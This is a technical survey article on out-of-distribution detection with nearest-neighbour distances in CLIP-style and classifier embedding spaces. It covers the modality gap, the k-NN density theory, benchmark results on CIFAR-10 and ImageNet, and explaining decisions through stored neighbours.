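# Out-of-distribution detection with nearest-neighbour distances in multimodal embedding spaces

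## The detection problem and the shared space of images and texts

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning system cannot properly handle. An ordinary image classifier assigns one of its fixed labels to every picture, even when none of them fits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. In a self-driving car, the same failure with an unfamiliar obstacle could cause a crash, so the system needs a way to alert the driver and hand over control.

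Many detectors work on embeddings. An embedding is the vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that a neural network called an encoder assigns to an input. A good encoder gives similar inputs nearby vectors. Vision-language models embed images and texts in one shared space. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. A detector that uses such a model stores the embeddings of known examples or class names as a reference set and measures how far a new input's embedding lies from it. Detectors often use the k-NN distance, which is the distance to the k-th nearest member of the reference set, and treat a large distance as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution.

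### New classes and new appearances

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the data or classes that the system should handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from elsewhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, found no formal definition in earlier work and wrote their own. They define a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution when some region of input-label pairs holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the reference distribution's. A photograph of a car is therefore OOD for a dataset of animals, since a car with the label "car" never occurs there. Benchmark builders rarely estimate these probabilities and instead treat an image as OOD if its true label is not on the list of known classes.

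Test data can differ from the known data through semantic shift, which introduces new classes, or covariate shift, which changes how the inputs look, for example through blur or a move from photographs to sketches. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift as leaving the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so one image can show both. For example, a sketch of a zebra shows both if the system's known examples are photographs of cats and dogs.

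In most of the literature, a detector should react only to new classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so the classifier should label it correctly instead of rejecting it. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classification, where a cautious designer may want the model to reject anything that deviates from its training data, including images from an unfamiliar scanner. The right definition depends on the system's purpose. This is a problem for detectors that rely on distance, because users cannot tell from a single number whether a new class or a dirty lens produced it.

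Several related fields study nearly the same problem under other names. Open-set recognition usually splits one dataset by class and holds out some classes until testing, whereas OOD detection treats a whole dataset as ID and other datasets as OOD. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that researchers in these fields have worked in isolation and keep presenting similar ideas as new.

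OOD inputs that closely resemble the known classes are called near-OOD, and they are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which are clearly different. CIFAR-10, for example, is a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. When it is the ID data, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, because both also show specific objects in much the same style. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

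This sorting by content does not work for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes are so varied. The benchmark instead sorts datasets by how well existing detectors perform on them. Those on which detectors do badly are near-OOD (SSB-hard and NINCO), and those on which they do well are far-OOD (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts by similarity of meaning and puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near-OOD group. A claim of good near-OOD performance on ImageNet therefore means little unless the reader knows which datasets were used.

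### Score, threshold and two measures of success

A detector reduces each input *x* to a score *S*(*x*) and compares the score with a threshold λ. With a distance as the score, the rule is

$$
\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) > \lambda, \qquad \text{otherwise accept it as ID.}
$$

Some papers use a similarity instead of a distance, which reverses the inequality. The designer can set λ using only ID data, by scoring some held-out ID inputs and choosing the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This is convenient because nobody can collect samples of everything that might turn up. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier authors tuned other settings, such as the neighbour number k, on the test data, which inflates the results. Their benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. A detector whose threshold was set with only ID data may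 therefore still have used OOD examples to tune its other settings.

The two most common measures of detection performance are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better.

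Suppose that four ID inputs have distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 from the reference set, and four OOD inputs have distances 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 16 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The ID input is closer in 14 of them, and the two exceptions pair the ID input at 0.7 with the OOD inputs at 0.5 and 0.6. AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.45 accepts three of the four ID inputs and no OOD inputs. To accept at least 95% of the ID inputs, the detector has to accept the fourth as well, which raises the threshold to 0.7. It then also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. Without the ID input at 0.7, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be 0, so this single input affects FPR95 much more than AUROC.

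Papers differ on which class they call positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, treats ID inputs as positive, as does the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive in the second version. The choice does not affect AUROC, but it does change FPR95. Under the later convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is 25% in the example. Both measures also depend on which OOD inputs the tester chose.

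### How CLIP learns a shared space

CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into the shared space, and a last step scales every vector to length 1.

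The model trains on batches of *N* image-text pairs. It computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between every image and every text in the batch. The results form an *N* × *N* table, with the *N* real pairs on the diagonal and *N*² − *N* mismatches elsewhere. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion mismatches per step.

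Write *u*ᵢ for the embedding of the i-th image and *v*ᵢ for that of its text. The loss for finding the right text for each image is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)} .
$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct text out of all the texts in the batch. A second loss, for finding the right image for each text, keeps *v*ᵢ fixed and sums over the images in the denominator:

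$$
\mathcal{L}_{T\to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_i/\tau)} .
$$

The full loss is the average of the two, hence the name symmetric contrastive loss.

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the model's probabilities. CLIP learns τ with its other parameters, starting from 0.07 and ending at 0.01. If the correct text's similarity to an image exceeds a wrong text's by 0.05, the model gives the correct text about twice the probability of the wrong one at a temperature of 0.07, and nearly 150 times the probability at 0.01.

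After training, CLIP can classify images into categories for which it had no labelled examples. The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP's 400 million training pairs probably include most things that a benchmark counts as unknown. For a detector built on CLIP, an OOD image is therefore one outside the user's list of classes, even if the training data contained many similar images.

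### Two distances, one ranking

Some papers report Euclidean (straight-line) distances between embeddings and others cosine similarities. For vectors *u* and *v* of length 1 the choice hardly matters. Expanding the square gives

$$
\|u-v\|^2 = u\cdot u + v\cdot v - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v),
$$

because *u*·*u* and *v*·*v* both equal 1 and *u*·*v* is the cosine. As the cosine falls, the distance rises, without exception. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and a right angle to about 1.41. Both measures therefore put the neighbours of any input in the same order and select the same k-th neighbour, and a detector that scores by that neighbour gives identical AUROC and FPR95 with either. Small discrepancies can appear when a detector averages over several neighbours, since the square root bends the scale. If the vectors are not of length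 1, the equivalence fails altogether.

### The modality gap

One might expect the embedding of a dog photograph to sit right beside that of the words "a photo of a dog". It does not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP's image embeddings occupy one region of the space and its text embeddings another, with clear distance between them, and named this the modality gap. They define it as the difference between the two centroids, that is, the average image embedding minus the average text embedding:

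$$
\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .
$$

The length of this vector was 0.82 on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) reports the same length on COCO for two sizes of CLIP. It reports 1.05 for SigLIP, a related model with a different contrastive loss, and about half that for SLIP, whose training also compares images with one another.

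For vectors of length 1, the mean squared distance over all image-text pairs, matched or not, exceeds the average of the image-to-image and text-to-text means by exactly the square of the gap (if each item's zero distance to itself is counted, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 items). A gap of 0.82 adds 0.67 to the average squared distance between an image and a text, which lowers their average cosine similarity by about 0.34. This difference is unrelated to what any picture shows. A detector that compares images only with images, or only with texts, can account for it when setting the threshold, but one that mixes image-to-image and image-to-text distances has to bring them to a common scale first.

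The difference in means is also a rough summary of how image and text embeddings differ. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that it accounts for most of the separation but not the whole mismatch between the two distributions, so shifting one set of embeddings by that difference would not make the distributions coincide.

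The cause of the gap is still unsettled. Liang and colleagues trace it to the start of training. In their account, a network with random weights already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, two networks produce different cones, and the contrastive loss then preserves the distance between them. A gap could survive training because subtracting the same amount from every image-text similarity leaves the loss unchanged.

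Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, think that the contrastive loss can create a modality gap as well as preserve one. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap and both encoders received the same type of input. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. The networks were tiny, so the experiment does not rule out a role for starting weights in CLIP, but it shows that a gap can arise even when the starting weights are identical. Temperature also affects the gap in CLIP. When Mistretta and colleagues fine-tuned it on COCO at a temperature of 1, the gap shrank to 0.007, though the model got worse at its tasks. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*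 (2025) lists other possible causes from other work, including mismatched training pairs and insufficient training.

A smaller gap does not guarantee a better model, either. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly narrowed as the text encoders grew, while accuracy on unfamiliar classification tasks rose and then fell.

### What to compare an input with

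CLIP's training loss compares images with texts but never with other images, so it is debatable whether distances between its image embeddings mean much. The most direct detectors nevertheless store the embeddings of known images and score a new image by its k-NN distance to them. A more compact alternative fits a distribution to those embeddings and uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to a mean, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Other detectors store class names, which is closer to how CLIP was trained, and some add negative texts (words or phrases outside the known classes) for OOD images to match. Still others combine images with words or let the reference set grow during use. AdaNeg, which Li and colleagues survey, does both, with a memory bank that collects the embeddings of test inputs as they arrive.

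## The case for comparing an input with stored examples

A detector that scores a new image by its k-NN distance to stored images does not need to assume anything about the shape of the known data in the embedding space.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) argues for comparing an input with stored examples. Earlier distance-based detectors had modelled each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around a mean. Sun and colleagues tested whether a trained classifier's embeddings were normally distributed within each class, and the test rejected normality. With thousands of examples, such a test would reject normality for almost any real data, so the result does not prove that a Gaussian is a bad model for detection, but it is a good reason to try a method that does not assume one.

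### The algorithm

Sun and colleagues worked with ordinary image classifiers and took the embedding φ(*x*) from the penultimate layer, just before the network computes its class scores.

1. Run every training image through the network, divide each embedding by its own length, and store the results *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ.
2. Do the same with the new image to get *z*\* = φ(*x*\*)/‖φ(*x*\*)‖.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from *z*\* to every stored embedding and sort the distances.
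4. Take the k-th smallest, *r*ₖ(*z*\*), and flag the image as OOD if it exceeds the threshold λ.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold using only the reference set. The method computes each stored embedding's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour, then sets the threshold to exclude the largest 5% of these distances, or whatever error rate the user will tolerate. This avoids holding out separate ID images. However, a network may pack the images it trained on more tightly than new images of the same classes, which would make the threshold too strict.

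Some authors use "k-NN score" for the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, rather than the distance to the k-th neighbour. *Catalyst* (2026) defines it as the average, although it credits the method to Sun and colleagues, who preferred the k-th distance. Sun and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well on ImageNet, and chose the k-th distance because it is easier to interpret as an estimate of density.

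### From a distance to a density

Where the ID data are dense, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest known example is short. This k-NN distance can therefore serve as a measure of density.

Embeddings of length 1 with *m* coordinates lie on the surface of a sphere. That surface has *m* − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of an ordinary globe has two. Draw a small patch around *z* that contains every point of the surface within distance *r*. Its size grows as *r* to the power *m* − 1, so it is about *c*·*r*^(*m*−1) for some constant *c*. Now widen the patch until it just reaches the k-th neighbour. It then holds k of the *n* stored examples, or a share k/*n* of the data. Density is share divided by size:

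$$
\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k/n}{c\, r_k(z)^{m-1}} = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}} .
$$

Only *r*ₖ(*z*) varies on the right-hand side, and the estimate falls as *r*ₖ(*z*) rises. Setting a threshold on the distance is therefore equivalent to setting one on the estimated density.

The density values themselves deserve little trust in high dimensions. With 512 coordinates, the size of the embeddings in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a distance that is 1% longer lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate converges on the true density, with an error rate that depends on

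$$
\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{m-1}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}} .
$$

For *m* = 512, *n* = 50,000 and *k* = 50, the first term is 0.99 and the second is 0.14. Halving the first would take 2⁵¹¹ times as many examples, so the proof gives no assurance at any realistic sample size. The detector can still work because it only needs to rank inputs, not estimate their densities. Real embeddings may also vary in far fewer than 511 directions, which would make density estimation easier than the formula suggests.

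### An example on a circle

With two coordinates, the unit sphere becomes a circle. In this example, four stored embeddings lie on the circle at 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°. The first three form a cluster, and the fourth is an outlier, perhaps a mislabelled image. One test input is at 15°, inside the cluster, and another is at 80°. The straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2).

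| k | Distance for the test at 15° | Distance for the test at 80° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.29 |

At k = 1 the second test input looks normal because it lies 0.17 from the stray reference, which is exactly the distance between neighbouring members of the cluster. A threshold that accepts the cluster therefore accepts this input too. At k = 2 or 3 the distance is measured to a member of the cluster instead, and it rises sharply. On a circle *c* is about 2, so the density estimates at k = 1 are 1.43 and 0.72, a ratio of two. At k = 3 they are 1.44 and 0.33, a ratio of more than four.

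Raising k to 4 makes the two test inputs hard to tell apart, because the cluster has only three members and the fourth-nearest reference to the input at 15° is therefore the stray at 90°. A good k is larger than any group of bad references and smaller than the smallest real class, but such a value may not exist. If the point at 90° were the only stored example of a rare class, the input at 80° might well belong to that class, and a detector with k = 2 would then wrongly reject it.

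### The theorem and its assumption

The density estimate covers only ID data. To say which inputs a detector ought to reject, one also has to know where OOD inputs fall. Suppose that a fraction ε of all inputs is OOD. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input with embedding *z* is ID:

$$
p(\text{ID}\mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)} .
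$$

An ideal detector would accept *z* when this probability reaches some chosen level β. The k-NN distance supplies an estimate of *p*ᵢₙ, but nobody knows *p*ₒᵤₜ in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that OOD data are uniform outside the dense ID region: *p*ₒᵤₜ equals a constant *c*₀ wherever the ID density is below a cut-off *t*, and zero everywhere else. Their theorem states that the k-NN detector then gives the same verdict as the Bayes rule with estimated densities, provided that

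$$
t = \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\lambda = \left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c\,n\,c_0}\right)^{\frac{1}{m-1}} .
$$

(They write the score as minus the distance, so their λ has the opposite sign.)

The proof starts by substituting the density formula into *r*ₖ(*z*) ≤ λ, which gives the equivalent condition that the estimated ID density is at least *t*. Where this condition holds, there is no OOD data by assumption, so the probability of ID is 1 and both rules accept. Where it fails, *p*ₒᵤₜ equals *c*₀ and (1 − ε)*p*ᵢₙ is less than βε*c*₀/(1 − β), so the probability of ID is below β and both rules reject.

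Sun and colleagues choose the cut-off *t* so that the theorem holds. This looks circular but does little harm, because the same λ would also be right if OOD data were spread evenly over the entire sphere. The result depends on OOD data being equally common on both sides of the boundary and all along it.

Near-OOD inputs violate that assumption. If the known classes include huskies and the unfamiliar inputs are mostly wolves, the OOD density peaks right beside the huskies, and an ideal detector would be stricter there than elsewhere on the sphere. A k-NN detector applies one threshold everywhere and has no data from which to learn where to be stricter. The theorem also equates the detector with an *estimated* Bayes rule, which is only as good as the density estimate. In practice nobody knows ε or *c*₀, so designers set λ by the 95% rule instead of the formula.

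### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of network. One was trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which favours a high probability for the correct class. The other was trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The main comparison was with SSD+, which fits a Gaussian to each class of the contrastive embeddings and scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance.

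On CIFAR-10, the k-NN detector stored 50,000 training images and used k = 50. Averaged over five OOD datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes, FPR95 with the contrastive network was 11.07% for k-NN and 16.52% for SSD+. With the cross-entropy network, it was 29.15% for k-NN and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was still better than k-NN on three of the five datasets, by as much as 19 points on house numbers, but it accepted 68% and 84% of the OOD images on the other two. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, even the contrastive k-NN detector accepted 38.83% of them.

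ImageNet was the harder test, with a thousand classes and four OOD datasets. The table shows FPR95 as a percentage. ODIN, one of the stronger competing methods, slightly adjusts the input image and then scores it by the classifier's class probabilities.

| Training loss | Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ODIN | 47.66 | 60.15 | 67.89 | 50.23 | 56.48 |
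| Cross-entropy | k-NN | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 |
| Contrastive | SSD+ | 57.16 | 78.23 | 81.19 | 36.37 | 63.24 |
| Contrastive | k-NN | 30.18 | 48.99 | 59.15 | 15.55 | 38.47 |

k-NN did much worse with plain cross-entropy features than with contrastive ones. With cross-entropy features, it did worse than ODIN on plants and animals (iNaturalist) and on both sets of scenes (SUN and Places), and its average was better only because it detected textures so well. The method therefore depends heavily on an encoder that puts similar images close together. CLIP's loss is also contrastive, but it compares images with texts, so these results do not establish how well k-NN works on CLIP's image embeddings.

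Sun and colleagues attribute the 24.77-point gap between k-NN and SSD+ on the same contrastive network to ImageNet's thousand classes, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the size of that gap. It reports results for k-NN and SSD on ImageNet with the same type of network, and these average 39.5% for k-NN and 42.3% for SSD over the same four OOD datasets (lower is better). The k-NN figure is close to the earlier one, but the parametric figure is about 20 points better, so much of the original gap probably came from how each team set up the parametric score. Over five datasets in the same comparison, ViM (31.28%) and NNGuide (27.88%), which also use the classifier's output, beat k-NN (38.88%).

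Normalising each embedding to length 1 mattered more than the choice of score. Sun and colleagues found that this step lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61.05 points. Without it, the detector must have accepted more than 99% of OOD images, which is worse than guessing. ID images tend to have longer embeddings than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two ID embeddings of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 are 4.5 apart. An OOD embedding and a stored one, both of length 2 and with a cosine of only 0.5, are just 2 apart, so the OOD image looks closer. After normalisation the distances are 0.45 and 1, so the ID image is closer. CLIP already scales its embeddings to length 1, so its final output doesn't need this step.

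### Local outlier factor

A k-NN distance of 0.2 may be normal near a class whose images vary a lot and suspicious near a class whose images all look alike. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed in 2000, corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

LOF first replaces the distance from a point *a* to a neighbour *b* with a "reachability distance", which is the larger of the actual distance between them and the distance from *b* to its own k-th nearest neighbour. This evens out random differences in distance among points very close to *b*. The local density of *a* is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours. LOF is then the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of *a*. A value near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its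 neighbours, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. For example, an input 0.2 from a cluster whose members are 0.02 apart has an LOF of about 10, but at the same distance from a cluster whose members are 0.2 apart, its LOF is about 1.

Sun and colleagues compared the local outlier factor (LOF) with the plain k-NN distance on CIFAR-10, using the same contrastive embeddings and k = 50 for both. LOF had an FPR95 of 40.06%, against 11.07% for the k-NN distance. The AUROC figures were closer, at 93.47% and 97.93%, which suggests that LOF ranked most inputs well but gave a minority of ID images very high scores. Contrastive training makes every class compact, which may leave few differences in density for LOF to correct. LOF can also score an OOD input too low when the closest stored examples are themselves isolated, because it compares the density around the input with the density around those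 examples. The comparison covers one encoder and one value of k, so it does not rule out LOF for embeddings in which some classes are much more spread out than others.

### How many neighbours

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used validation data to pick one for each dataset: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values do not follow a simple rule. On CIFAR-10, k is 1% of the number of training images per class (5,000). On CIFAR-100 it is 40% (of 500), and on ImageNet it is about the size of a whole class.

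*Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić, 2023) tabulates results for different values of k. The ID data were aerial photographs of 27 urban classes, such as harbours and car parks, with 500 stored images per class. Each input was scored by its average cosine distance to the k nearest stored images. Averaged over four OOD datasets, FPR95 stayed between 13.8% and 14.6% for every k from 1 to 50, then rose to 15.6% at 100 and 19.2% at 200.

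The average is flat, but FPR95 moved in opposite directions for different kinds of OOD input. For aerial photographs of rural classes, which resemble the ID data most, it fell from 23.95% at k = 1 to 15.03% at k = 100. For everyday objects photographed from the ground, it rose from 3.85% to 9.81% over the same range and reached 18.19% at k = 200. The best k therefore depends on the kind of OOD input the detector will encounter, which its designer does not know. AUROC hardly changed with k, so a designer who looked only at AUROC would miss these trends.

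### Which layer

A deep network computes a series of representations, and a detector can search for neighbours in any of them. During contrastive training, Sun and colleagues' network had a projection head, a small module that reduced the penultimate layer's 2,048 numbers to 128. On every OOD dataset they tested, searching in the penultimate layer worked better than searching in the head's output, probably because the head discards information.

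One can also compare inputs closer to the network's output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) searches among the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Its example is a handwritten digit that the network labels as a 2. The digit's score for "2" is not very unusual, but its scores for "0" and "8" do not fit with it, and only a comparison of the whole set of scores reveals the mismatch. A reference set of logits is small, with one number per class for each example, but it keeps only the information the classifier needed to tell the known classes apart.

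Earlier layers hold other information, such as texture and simple shapes. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven families of image encoders and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging the scores from several layers was often better still, most reliably with CLIP. Their method tries different combinations of layers on unlabelled ID images and keeps the one whose scores are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. With ImageNet as ID data, this cut the average FPR95 from 45.61% to 29.01% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 42.27% to 30.70% for CLIP ViT-B/16. However, ViT-B/16's FPR95 on one set of scenes worsened from 37.41% to 45.58%.

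Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored images by their similarity to class names, so their results are only indirect evidence for k-NN detectors. The results do show that CLIP's intermediate layers contain useful information that its final embedding lacks. A k-NN detector could use this information by keeping a separate reference set for each layer, but it would need several times the memory and search time.

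### Which examples to store

Storing every training image is unnecessary, at least on ImageNet. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the images, about ten per class, and lowered k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. According to the density formula, k has to shrink along with the number of stored images, *n*, because the k-th neighbour stays at about the same distance if k/*n* is unchanged. However, two random samples can have the same FPR95 while accepting different OOD images, which matters to a user who has to defend a particular decision. A random 1% could also leave a rare class with no examples.

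Some detectors search only part of the reference set, such as a version in the Bayesian study that looks for the k-th neighbour within a single class. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares around twenty OOD scores, including a single-class version of k-NN, in a system that rotates, scales or shears an image to make its OOD score as low as possible before classifying it. A distance-based score worked best on each of the four main datasets, but the best one was different each time: ordinary k-NN for handwritten digits, k-NN within the predicted class for digits and letters together, a k-NN score that mixes Euclidean and cosine distance for 3D shapes, and the distance to a class average for sketches. On rotated photographs, k-NN within the predicted class raised one classifier's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%,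 while a score based on the logits alone raised it to 48.3%.

This is good evidence that k-NN distance tracks how typical an image looks. But a detector that should react only to new classes could give false alarms, since the distance evidently rises when someone turns a familiar object on its side.

A designer can also alter the stored embeddings. Liu and colleagues noticed that some training embeddings lie far from the centre of the data and close to OOD inputs, like the stray on the circle. Their remedy, Feature Bank Enhancement, takes each coordinate *j* separately. It computes the mean μⱼ over the whole reference set and a distance *d*ⱼ that covers a chosen percentage of the values, and then moves anything further out back to the boundary:

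$$
z_{ij}^{*} = \min\bigl(\max(z_{ij},\ \mu_j - d_j),\ \mu_j + d_j\bigr).
$$

The change does not alter new inputs. On ImageNet, it lowered the FPR95 of plain k-NN on iNaturalist by 5.65 points and added a few seconds to a run of more than four minutes. Applying it to NNGuide gave the best overall result, reducing the average FPR95 from 27.88% to 25.29%.

Liu and colleagues present this mainly as progress on near-OOD inputs, but their near-OOD dataset is iNaturalist, which the current version of OpenOOD counts as far-OOD. Their theoretical support is a simulation in which ID features follow a Gaussian and OOD features follow a wider, skewed distribution. For every width and skew they tried, clipping made it more likely that an ID input was closer to a training example than an OOD input was. This is encouraging, but the simulation assumes the pattern that makes clipping useful.

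The clipping boundaries come from the whole reference set, regardless of class. If a class is distinctive because of an extreme value in some coordinate, clipping therefore removes part of what sets it apart. Liu and colleagues observed that performance declined when they clipped too much, and suggest that this was because information was lost.

### What the neighbours tell a person

A k-NN detector can show its user the stored images that a score is based on, which Dimitrić and colleagues count among the method's advantages. Explaining a network's output by neighbouring examples is an older idea than Sun and colleagues' detector, and Papernot and McDaniel (2018) developed it in detail in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*.

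Their method uses the labels of the neighbours and ignores the distances. For a new input, it finds the 75 nearest training examples at every layer of the network. For each possible label, it then counts the neighbours with a different label. To judge whether a count is high, the method compares it with the counts for several hundred held-out examples with known labels. If 6% of those counts are at least as high, the label gets a value of 6%. The method predicts the label with the highest value and reports that value as the prediction's "credibility".

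For a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6% on pictures of letters and 9% on digits rotated by 45°, while the network's own class probabilities averaged 33% and 31%. For a network trained on house numbers, credibility averaged 15% on photographs of animals and vehicles, while the class probability averaged 52%. These gaps overstate the advantage of credibility because the two scales differ. Many ordinary house numbers also received low credibility, while their class probabilities were almost always above 80%. A fair comparison would need AUROC or FPR95.

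Neighbours can also share a label without being close to the input. An input far from all the training data can have 75 neighbours with the same label, and a method that only counts labels would not flag it. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (Papernot and Frosst, 2019) describes the method as a way to recognise unfamiliar data from anomalies in the network's internal representations, but the method does this only when the layers or the neighbours disagree.

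The neighbours helped find errors in data. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images with high credibility for a label other than their official one, and found digits with plainly wrong labels, such as a 4 marked as a 9. Similarly, when a k-NN detector accepts an image it should have rejected, an engineer can check the nearest stored images for any that are mislabelled or irrelevant and delete them.

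Explaining why a network made a prediction is harder. Papernot and McDaniel studied a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known classifier had labelled "basketball" and an earlier study had used as a sign of racial bias. They retrieved the ten nearest training images of basketball, which showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players dressed in white on green lawns. Papernot and McDaniel conjecture that the ball played an important part in the original prediction.

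The evidence for that is that cropping the photograph changed the prediction. The neighbours alone could not have provided this evidence, because they resembled the photograph in several ways at once, including skin colour, clothing, arm position and the ball. They also had to show basketball, because Papernot and McDaniel searched only within the predicted class. A list of neighbours suggests hypotheses that a person can then test.

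The nearest neighbours explain the detector's verdict faithfully, because the score is the distance to the k-th neighbour and deleting that image changes the score. They do not explain why the encoder put these images close together. When the detector rejects an image, the neighbours help even less. They are only the least distant examples, and they do not show whether the image is far away because it belongs to a new class or because the camera was out of focus. Some stored images, known as hubs, are neighbours of a great many inputs and reveal little about any of them. With CLIP, the reference set contains only images that the user chose to store, so the neighbours do not show which of CLIP's 400 million training pairs shaped the embedding.

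An attacker can alter an input so that its nearest stored examples come from the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel changed images slightly so that their representation in the network's first layer came close to that of an image from another class. The attack fooled their nearest-neighbour method on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They point out that many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people too, or had visibly turned into the other digit.

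## The case for fitting a distribution to the reference set

A k-NN detector scores an input using only a few nearby images, so it doesn't use what the rest could reveal about the shape of the data. The argument for fitting a distribution is that a few fitted numbers, such as the mean of each class, use the same data better. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so one mislabelled image shifts its class mean by less than a thousandth of the distance between the image and the mean. In a k-NN detector with k = 1, the same image makes any input close to it appear in-distribution.

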